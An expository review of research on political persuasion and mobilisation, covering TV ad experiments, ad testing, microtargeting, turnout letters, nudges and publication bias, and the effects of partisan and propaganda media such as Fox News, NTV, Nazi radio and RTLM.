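### A television campaign in Texas that faded within a week

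The first large randomised experiment with paid political advertising took place in Texas in January 2006, during Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. The campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomise about $2 million of television and radio advertising (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, 2011).

In 18 of the state's media markets, the researchers randomly chose when the television ads would start and how many would run. The main ad showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about his pride in the state. Every day, interviewers phoned a random sample of voters in each market and asked whom they would vote for, without mentioning the ads.

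Campaigns buy television time in gross rating points. One point is one viewing for every 100 people, so 1,000 points average ten viewings per person. According to the study, as quoted in Washington Monthly (2012), 1,000 rating points raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the week the ads ran. A week later, the effect of the same ads was −0.17 percentage points.

J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* estimates that the heaviest TV advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry cost about $3 million a week statewide, or less than $5 for each voter it won over. But Perry would have lost those voters again before the March primary. Radio ads had no significant effect.

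Washington Monthly suggests that voters may adjust their opinion of a candidate when they see an ad but not remember the information that changed it. Their opinion would drift back once the ads stopped, although another ad could move it again. A campaign would therefore have to keep advertising until election day.

### Television ads and official vote counts

The Texas experiment measured what people told interviewers months before the general election, at a time when there was relatively little advertising. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) studied official results from the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections, when both sides advertised heavily.

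They compared neighbouring counties in the same state, using the border method that Shapiro and colleagues applied to consumer brands. Each pair had on average only about 5% of the two markets' population, too little to shape a campaign's advertising plans. They used records of broadcasts and viewing to work out how often people in each county had seen the ads.

When the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's lead grew by about 0.5 percentage points. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate a persuasion rate of between 0.01% and 1.1%, far below the 12% for Fox News. But a few dozen 30-second ads are much less exposure than a channel people can watch all year.

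A half-point change can still decide a close state. In 2020, about 5 million people voted for president in Georgia, and Biden won by 11,779 votes. Half a percentage point was about 25,000 votes, so the effect of a 22-ad advantage per person would have been about twice Biden's lead. If the effect is proportional to the number of ads, an advantage of about ten ads per person would have matched his lead.

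Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that television advertising costs about $170 per vote, so 25,000 votes would cost about $4.3 million. This assumes that ads worked as well in Georgia in 2020 as in the earlier elections, and that the other side did not respond. If the other side had bought as many extra ads, the advantage would have disappeared.

This result requires very few people to change their behaviour. If 12,500 people, or one voter in 400, switch sides, a lead grows by 25,000 votes. No survey of ordinary size could detect such a change.

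### Changing minds or changing who votes

Ads can also increase a candidate's lead by changing who votes, even if no one switches sides. Suppose 50,000 Democrats and 50,000 Republicans would normally vote in a county. If Democratic ads bring out 250 more Democrats and discourage 250 Republicans from voting, turnout is still 100,000, but the Democrat leads by 500 votes, or half a percentage point.

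Spenkuch and Toniatti think that much of the effect of television ads comes from changing which party's supporters vote. They found almost no effect on total turnout. But when they compared the voting records of party supporters who lived near each other on opposite sides of a border between television markets, they found that the difference in turnout between Democrats and Republicans depended on which party had advertised more.

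Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They found that ads had a much larger effect in less prominent races. Each broadcast of an ad had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives as in a presidential race, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for other state offices, such as attorney general.

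Turnout cannot easily explain this difference. A Democrat who votes because of an ad will usually support the party's candidates in every race, so ads that work by changing who votes should help all of those candidates about equally. But Sides and colleagues found that ads for one office had little effect on races for other offices. They also found no consistent link between advertising and the relative turnout of the two parties.

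Persuasion fits the pattern better, because voters know less about candidates for lower offices and have weaker opinions of them. In 2007, only 66% of Americans could name their governor. In surveys of hundreds of thousands of voters, advertising was also more strongly linked to what people knew and thought about the candidates in these races than in presidential ones. Similarly, Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies found that visits worked better when voters had little other information.

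The evidence that political ads persuade voters is strong for races below the presidential level and weaker for presidential races. Presidential ads have such a small effect that any influence they have on other races by changing turnout would be hard to detect.

### Survey experiments with 49 presidential ads

Average effects might be small because an ad persuades some people and puts others off, or because a few excellent ads are mixed with many useless ones. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, tested these possibilities during the 2016 presidential campaign. In 29 separate weeks between March and November, the researchers showed new campaign ads to a sample of Americans and a car insurance ad to a control group. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

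The average ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7), which was not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and effects were similar in battleground states and elsewhere. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts on average, although Democrats responded more to ads that favoured their own side.

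The experiments also show how publication bias could lead to a false theory. Only four of the 59 estimates for opinion of a candidate were statistically significant, and three of those were negative. The largest positive estimate was 0.43 points, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. If the researchers had published only these four, readers might have tried to explain why one ad worked and three backfired, even though the variation across all 59 experiments was no larger than chance could explain.

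Each experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants, so the study could easily have missed modest differences between ads. A much larger collection of tests did find some.

### How much campaigns gain from testing their ads

Campaigns increasingly run their own survey experiments before they buy airtime. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test of a candidate ad that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning groups in 2018 and 2020. There were 146 experiments, with 617 video ads and about 500,000 people. Because the set is complete, publication bias cannot have inflated the average effects.

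The table shows the effects on voting intention straight after people saw an ad, in percentage points. The standard deviations leave out chance variation:

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, congressional and state races | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences in how well ads persuade people are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Many ads are 50% more or less persuasive than the typical one.

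Nobody could reliably tell in advance which ads would work better. Research assistants rated each ad on features such as its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it gave facts about a candidate. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently, and some that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020. That inconsistency is a reason for caution about Broockman and Kalla's finding that specific facts persuade better, which came from a single presidential race.

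A campaign can make several ads, test them and run the one that performs best. If the ads' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average, the best of ten will typically be nearly 80% more persuasive than the average ad. In practice, the campaign will sometimes pick the wrong ad because of errors in the tests, and it has to pay for the tests and the ads it discards.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a campaign would gain by testing its ads, after paying to make and test them. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000, testing it on one person costs $2.50 and winning a vote with an untested ad costs $200. Testing would add 1,581 votes (about 32%) to the 5,000 that a $1 million campaign would win without it, and 15,197 votes (about 61%) to the 25,000 that a $5 million campaign would win. Larger campaigns benefit more because they can afford more tests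 and show the winning ad to more people. In the simulation, campaigns did best by spending 10% to 13% of their advertising budget on testing.

The simulation assumes that the ads that do best in a survey also do best on air, which nobody has tested directly with a large number of ads. The effect of an ad that is strong at first might also fade faster than the effects of other ads.

Ads have much larger effects in surveys than on actual votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that each extra viewing raised a candidate's vote share by about 0.01 percentage points, whereas one viewing of a presidential ad in the 2020 tests moved voting intention by 0.8 points, roughly 70 times as much. Survey participants had just watched the ad, while many television viewers ignore ads or forget them before they vote.

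### Political microtargeting and Cambridge Analytica

Microtargeting means using personal data to choose which message each voter sees. It can help only if different people respond best to different messages. The 59 experiments found little evidence that they do, and Coppock and colleagues warn campaigns to think carefully before paying for microtargeting. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, removing only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data had no detectable effect.

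Targeting can also help a campaign avoid paying for viewers it cannot persuade. According to Spenkuch and Toniatti, Barack Obama's 2012 campaign estimated that using detailed data to choose television slots made its advertising about 14% more efficient than in 2008.

The most direct test of microtargeting, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin et al., 2023), found a larger benefit. The researchers first tested ads about policy issues and used machine learning to predict which ad would persuade each person most. In a new survey experiment, they compared this method with showing everyone the best single ad or a randomly chosen one. Microtargeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than these alternatives, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues studied. Using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable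 extra gain, so a campaign might need to know little more about a voter than their age or party.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claims made for Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 election. The company acquired data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly without the users' knowledge, and boasted that it could predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. After a long investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology.

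No public experiment has measured how many votes Cambridge Analytica won. Even the studies that matched product ads to personality reported at most 50% more purchases, and critics disputed their design. If microtargeting had made a typical presidential ad 70% more persuasive, the ad's immediate effect in a survey would have risen from about 0.8 points to 1.4. That increase would be valuable to a campaign, but much smaller than the influence over voters that the company advertised.

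### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts on social media, also tried to influence the 2016 election. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) cites research that found people clicked on Russian-bought Facebook ads about ten times as often as on typical ads. But clicks are a poor measure of persuasion, as eBay's search ads showed. People may also click on a political ad because they already agree with it.

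Eady and colleagues (2023) examined the agency's activity on Twitter in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election*. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and used the users' feeds to work out which posts from Russian accounts each person could have seen. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw the most. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news media than from the Russian accounts.

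The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. But exposure was not random, and the sample was too small to detect a shift of a few votes in a thousand. The study also did not cover the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which reached voters largely through news coverage.

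## Getting people to vote, pay or enrol

Getting people to vote can be easier than changing whom they vote for. In 2006, a single letter that didn't mention the candidates raised turnout in a Michigan primary by 8 percentage points.

### Letters that revealed who had voted

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned 180,002 Michigan households to receive one of four letters or none, with about 20,000 households in each letter group. The letters went out 11 days before the election. All four urged people to do their civic duty and vote, and three added social pressure. Michigan's public records show whether each person voted, but not for whom.

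| Letter | What it added to the reminder of duty | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | A notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with an update to follow after the election | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The household's and neighbours' records, with an update to follow | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

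These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who threw the letter away unread. About 12% of people who would otherwise have stayed at home voted because of the Neighbors letter. Earlier experiments with a single piece of ordinary mail had usually raised turnout by less than 1 point. The Neighbors letter cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing.

Gerber and colleagues explain the results with a standard model, in which a person votes if

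pB + D > C

B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, p is the chance that one vote decides the election, and C is the burden of voting, such as the time it takes. Since p is almost zero, a person votes if D, the satisfaction of having voted, is greater than C. Part of D is private satisfaction at doing one's duty. The rest is pride or shame at what others might think, which matters only if they could find out.

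Most Americans already accept that they ought to vote, so reminding them of that duty adds little. The Neighbors letter made it much more likely that others would find out who hadn't voted, so it changed the consequences of not voting rather than people's opinion of voting. This makes it a borderline case of persuasion, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition excludes coercion.

Gerber and colleagues found that the letters changed people's underlying inclination to vote by about the same amount whether they had voted often or rarely in the past. The social pressure could have backfired. In one earlier experiment, telling people not to litter led to more littering than saying nothing, and shame might have weakened the sense of duty in people who usually vote. Many households did phone to demand removal from the mailing list.

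The election was also quiet, with a statewide turnout of only 17.7%. A presidential election leaves fewer non-voters to mobilise, although people might be more ashamed of missing it.

### Canvassing, calls, texts and Facebook messages

Most efforts to raise turnout have smaller effects. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* reports an average effect of about 2.5 points per person contacted across 71 canvassing experiments. The effect was substantially smaller in Europe than in the United States, and two Danish experiments found no effect. CallHub, which sells calling and texting software to campaigns, puts the effect of phone calls at 1 to 3 points. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern University.

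The type of election may explain some of the variation. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to an election's prominence, and that many experiments took place in obscure elections. CallHub says canvassing generally raises turnout by 5 to 8 percentage points, but reports that Mann and Haenschen found an increase of only about 2.5 in prominent elections. *Getting the Message Out* found that mail had larger effects in primaries, but that its effects had no clear relationship with other measures of prominence, such as overall turnout or the winner's margin.

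Facebook tested a form of social pressure during the 2010 congressional elections (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). It showed 98% of users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had already voted. A small group saw the message without the pictures, and another saw no message. The message with the pictures raised turnout, but the message alone had no measurable effect.

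Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* reports that the message led 340,000 more people to vote, or about one in 180 users in the experiment. Bond and colleagues attribute most of these votes to the influence of friends, which is harder to measure than the message's direct effect on those who saw it.

A much more intensive digital campaign had little effect on turnout in 2020. The left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared 1.7 million voters, who received an average of 754 ad impressions each, with a control group of 288,000. Acronym had chosen people who were neither strongly for nor against Trump and who probably knew little about politics.

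A pollster had compared earlier advertising experiments to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. This experiment tested the whole campaign and found an average effect on turnout of −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was only just statistically significant.

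*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts the cost at $4.46 per voter. At that price, each extra voter among the Biden leaners cost about $1,100, more than 500 times as much as with the Neighbors letter. But Acronym's main aim was to persuade people to support Biden, and the experiment could not measure whom they voted for.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Governments also try to get people to pay fines, get vaccinated or enrol in savings plans. Many use nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that do not forbid any option or significantly change financial incentives. Common examples are reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with what other people do.

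More than 200 government teams around the world now design such changes. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two of these "nudge units" in the United States and compared their trials with trials in academic journals. In one government trial, for example, members of the armed forces received a letter encouraging them to re-enrol in a savings plan. The table combines the published results with details from the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020):

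| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Publication bias, which the small size of the academic trials made worse, explains about 70% of the gap. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without any significant result has only about a 10% chance of reaching a journal. The nudge units recorded every trial, so publication bias does not affect their average.

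Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the nudges. Academic researchers more often dealt with people in person, while the units relied more on letters and emails. Having academics involved does not explain the gap, because government trials they helped run had an average effect of only 1 point.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, on the blog Data Colada, that the 8.7-point average combines results from nudges too different to compare and includes some invalid tests. The 1.4-point average also cannot predict the effect of a particular letter, but it is useful to an agency planning many similar letters, especially as a reworded letter usually costs no more to send than the old one.

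### What remains after correcting for publication bias

A larger collection of published studies, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), set off a dispute over whether nudges work at all. It combined 447 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In the average government trial, 17% of people acted without a nudge. An effect of 0.43 standard deviations would raise that share by roughly 15 percentage points, about ten times what the nudge units achieved.

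Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by combining several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fitted best. The average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. For nudges that mainly provide information, the average effect fell from 0.25 to zero.

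Maier and colleagues' data fitted a zero average and a non-zero average about equally well. This result does not show that nudges do nothing, though the title of their article is easy to misread that way. Effects also varied widely, so some nudges could work even if the average was zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and obtained averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

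Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the assumption in some of these corrections that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, the models imply that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would also fit if most nudges helped a little, a few helped a lot and hardly any backfired.

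Replication Index calculates that, even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with positive true effects have an average effect of 0.26. That average is bound to be positive because it excludes every nudge that backfires, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a new nudge. The government trials are better evidence because they include the failures, and they still show a small average gain.

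A wider synthesis of meta-analyses also found a small effect, averaging 0.063 standard deviations after correction (95% credible interval 0.044 to 0.08), according to the summary by New Economics Papers (2025). If 17% of people would act without a nudge, that is an increase of about 2 percentage points, close to what the nudge units found. According to Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, researchers cannot reliably predict when a nudge will work, fail or backfire.

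### Why defaults can do more than messages

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Szaszi and colleagues warn against expecting large and consistent effects from nudges, but they name defaults as one of the few exceptions. DellaVigna and Linos left the only default trial out of their main analysis, and point out that nudge units might achieve more if governments let them change defaults more often.

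The corrected estimates are less certain. Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to how a choice is structured. After correction, the average effect for the group was 0.12 standard deviations, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.43.

A message can fail at several points before anyone acts on it. Suppose an employer writes to 1,000 workers who have not joined its pension plan. If 500 read the letter, 100 of them decide to join and half of those complete the form, 50 people enrol.

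If the employer instead enrols all 1,000 workers and lets them opt out, those who ignore the letter or put off the form stay in the plan. Even if 200 opt out, 800 remain. Some workers may also take the default as a recommendation, but the default works even on people who have never thought about pensions.

Many of the 800 may have no opinion about the plan, and some would have declined if the employer had asked them, so the 750 extra members are not evidence that the employer was 16 times as persuasive. Setting a default also requires control over the procedure, which a canvasser or an advertiser usually doesn't have.

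### Why actions can change when opinions do not

In the voting model, a small push is enough when the reasons for and against acting are nearly balanced. Someone who thinks people should vote but rarely gets round to it may need only a reason to go today. Getting a loyal Republican to vote for a Democrat usually means overcoming many beliefs at once, which helps explain why late canvassing in general elections changed so few votes.

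This also limits how much a stronger push can achieve. Gerber and colleagues' analysis implies that the letters produced the most votes among people who already had about an even chance of voting. 62% of people sent the Neighbors letter did not vote, despite the threat of exposure to their neighbours. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours.

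Voting and filling in a form also take little effort, and a campaign succeeds if people do them once. Behaviour that takes more effort or has to continue is harder to change. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural interventions without financial incentives effectively reduce climate change. Many climate-friendly habits, such as using less energy at home, take repeated effort.

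Repeating a successful message may not work. The effect of the Michigan letters faded in later elections, according to J-PAL, perhaps partly because interest in a presidential contest overshadowed the social pressure. In 2025, letters from volunteers with the American group Vote Forward raised turnout by an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in a Pennsylvania court election, according to the group's *2025 Results*. In two other campaigns, the letters had no effect on people who had already received letters in an earlier drive.

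## Partisan television and propaganda radio

Voters may glance at a letter once, but they can watch a news channel they like for hours every week, for years. Researchers can't assign people to years of television, so most evidence on long exposure comes from natural experiments, in which cable contracts, transmitter locations or hills happened to determine who could receive a station.

### The spread of Fox News

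In October 1996, Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a 24-hour channel well to the right of the other main American television news. It needed local cable companies to carry it, and most towns had only one cable company, with room for a limited number of channels, so neighbouring towns often got Fox News years apart. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed up early, carried it in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed up late.

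DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used these differences to study 9,256 towns. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel, adjusting for each town's population and the size of its cable system. Republicans gained 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points more than in towns without it in the same county. The towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans in elections before it existed.

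Only about 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. Many people told a survey that they had watched Fox News in the past week, but far fewer recorded a full half-hour of it in a viewing diary:

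| Towns compared | Republican gain | Persuasion rate, anyone who recalled watching | Persuasion rate, half an hour or more in the diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same congressional district | 0.4 points | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Same county | 0.7 points | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The 12% quoted earlier for Fox News is the diary figure from the first row. All four rates come from the same election.

Republican candidates for the Senate also gained about 0.7 points, although Fox News hardly covered most of their races. This suggests the channel changed how people felt about the parties, not just about Bush. Fox News also raised turnout, so part of the effect came from getting more people to vote. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels.

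These estimates are somewhat fragile. An earlier draft of the study found no effect. When DellaVigna and Kaplan gave every town equal weight, the within-district estimate fell to 0.14 points and was no longer statistically significant, although the within-county estimate was still 0.4 points.

### Channel numbers and much larger estimates

Within a few years almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox News's channel number instead. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever position was free. The position of Fox News did not predict how a county had voted in 1996 or how much Fox News was watched by local satellite subscribers, who had a different channel list.

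Moving Fox News one standard deviation up the channel list raised viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week and the Republican vote by 0.3 points. The 2.5 minutes is an average, so some people's viewing could have risen by enough to change their votes. If one person in 100 watched four more hours a week and everyone else watched the same as before, the average would rise by about as much. Fox News would then have had to persuade about 30% of those people to vote Republican to produce the 0.3-point increase.

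Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened if no cable system had carried Fox News. The Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008.

The two studies' estimates for 2000 are closer than they look. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News could get it. Using the earlier study's method with better data gives a gain of 0.26 to 0.36 points. A gap remains, because this is the gain in places that had the channel, while the 0.46 points are for the whole country.

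The figures for 2004 and 2008 are much larger for other reasons. The channel's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008, its coverage moved further to the right, and viewers in the model carry their changed opinions from one election into the next.

The later figures also depend on extrapolation. The average person in the model watched a little over an hour of Fox News a week. If 2.5 minutes add 0.3 points, an hour adds about 7, close to the estimate for 2008. But people who watch a channel because its number is convenient may have weak opinions and be easier to persuade than its regular audience. The 2008 estimate implies that John McCain, who lost to Barack Obama by 7 points, would have lost by about 20 without Fox News. No presidential candidate had lost by that much since 1972. Without the channel, the Republicans would probably have adapted their campaign, and some viewers would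 have found another conservative outlet.

Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that 58% of Fox News viewers who started the 2000 election cycle as Democrats had switched to the Republicans by the end of it. The figure for 2008 was 28%. These persuasion rates are not comparable with those in the table. The rates for MSNBC, which became a liberal channel after 2006, were only 16% and 8%, so a partisan channel does not automatically persuade many people.

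### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

None of these studies observed what individual viewers learned or came to believe. Broockman and Kalla (2025) did so in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN in September 2020, when Donald Trump was running for re-election. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC. Of the 763 people who took part, they randomly chose 304 and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for four weeks. The other 459 received no offer.

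Participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get paid. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports that they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that participants watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in total. Before the experiment, they had watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week.

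CNN and Fox News covered different events. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, reports that CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failure to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox News devoted 2,086.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that people paid to watch CNN were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. They became more doubtful that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad, but they did not come to like CNN any better.

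The participants' party identification did not change, nor did their attitudes on race, policing and climate change. Broockman and Kalla also found no effect on how participants voted in November, but with a sample of 763, they could easily have missed a change of 1 or 2 points.

When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox News. Two months later the changes in their opinions had largely disappeared, although Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. Participants may have forgotten what they saw on CNN, or Fox News may have restored their old opinions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it had no group that stopped watching both channels.

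The results may also not apply to Fox News viewers who would have refused to watch CNN no matter how much they were paid. Participants who expected a quiz probably watched more closely than they normally would.

### Independent television in Russia

During Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in areas with and without NTV's signal, after adjusting for other differences between them.

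NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of the government's potential supporters may have stayed at home.

The main weakness of this comparison is that areas with a signal could have differed politically in ways the researchers did not measure. Survey data on individuals partly address this concern. Enikolopov and colleagues found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because opposition supporters chose an opposition channel.

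The effect may have been so large partly because the government party, Unity, was only about three months old. Few voters could have had a settled opinion of it, much as American voters know little about candidates for lower offices. NTV's owner favoured a rival party, so the study measures the effect of a second partisan channel breaking a monopoly, rather than the effect of impartial news.

### German radio before and after the Nazis took control

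Germany is a rare case of the same broadcaster changing sides. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government controlled political news on the radio and used it against the Nazis. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took control of the radio before the election on 5 March.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas where geography made radio access better or worse. When radio news was hostile to the Nazis, their vote grew more slowly in areas with better access. An earlier version of the study reports that about one month of Nazi broadcasting wiped out this difference. Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

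The Nazis' share of the national vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933, but radio was only one possible reason. The new government was also arresting its opponents and letting its paramilitaries attack them. Comparing areas with good and bad radio reception removes the effect of this intimidation only if it was about equally severe in both. Because the ballot was secret, the researchers also had to infer how listeners voted from the results of whole areas.

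Adena and colleagues found that the anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. In places where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced support for anti-Semitic policies.

Propaganda also backfired in Croatia, where many villages near the border could pick up Serbian public radio. *Cross-border media and nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied these villages about a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Many Croats tuned in for music and entertainment but also heard nationalist content meant for Serbs. Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in villages with reception, and anti-Serb graffiti was more common there.

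The Fox News viewers who watched CNN did not react this way, although most of them disliked the channel. CNN gave them new facts about a politician they supported. The Serbian broadcasts offended the listeners' nation, which may be why they had the opposite effect.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan station RTLM encouraged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Apart from the government's station, it had little competition. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages that could receive RTLM with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He measured participation in the violence by counting the people later prosecuted for it in each village. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. Much of the effect on militia violence came from killings spreading from villages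 with reception to their neighbours.

Critics doubt that a signal map shows who listened, since many Rwandans had no radio. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators and concluded that most of them joined in because someone recruited them face to face. His conclusion is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which attributes about 90% of the violence to other causes than radio.

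It is also unclear how much of the effect was persuasion. RTLM broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to attack, and it made clear that the authorities approved of the killing. Someone who already hated Tutsis could have learned from the radio that it was now safe to attack them.

### Experiments with social media feeds

Social media companies decide what to show each user, so researchers can randomise what people see over long periods more easily than with television. In one experiment, Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. His slides *Social Media and Polarization* (2024) report that the feed substantially affected which news people read, and that Facebook's algorithm showed them less news from the other side. In the published study, news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but did not change their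 political opinions.

Before the 2020 presidential election, academics and Meta ran larger experiments as part of the project that also removed political ads from some users' feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first, and found no significant change in polarisation or political attitudes after three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the treatment group. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

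These results probably have several causes. Participants could still get political news from television, websites and friends, and many had firm opinions by the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Changes in what the feed showed could also offset each other. Facebook's newest-first feed, for instance, contained less uncivil content but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, which may have made the comparison less informative.

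Most importantly, the participants had used these platforms for years. Three months without an algorithm may not undo what people have learned from it or change which accounts they follow.

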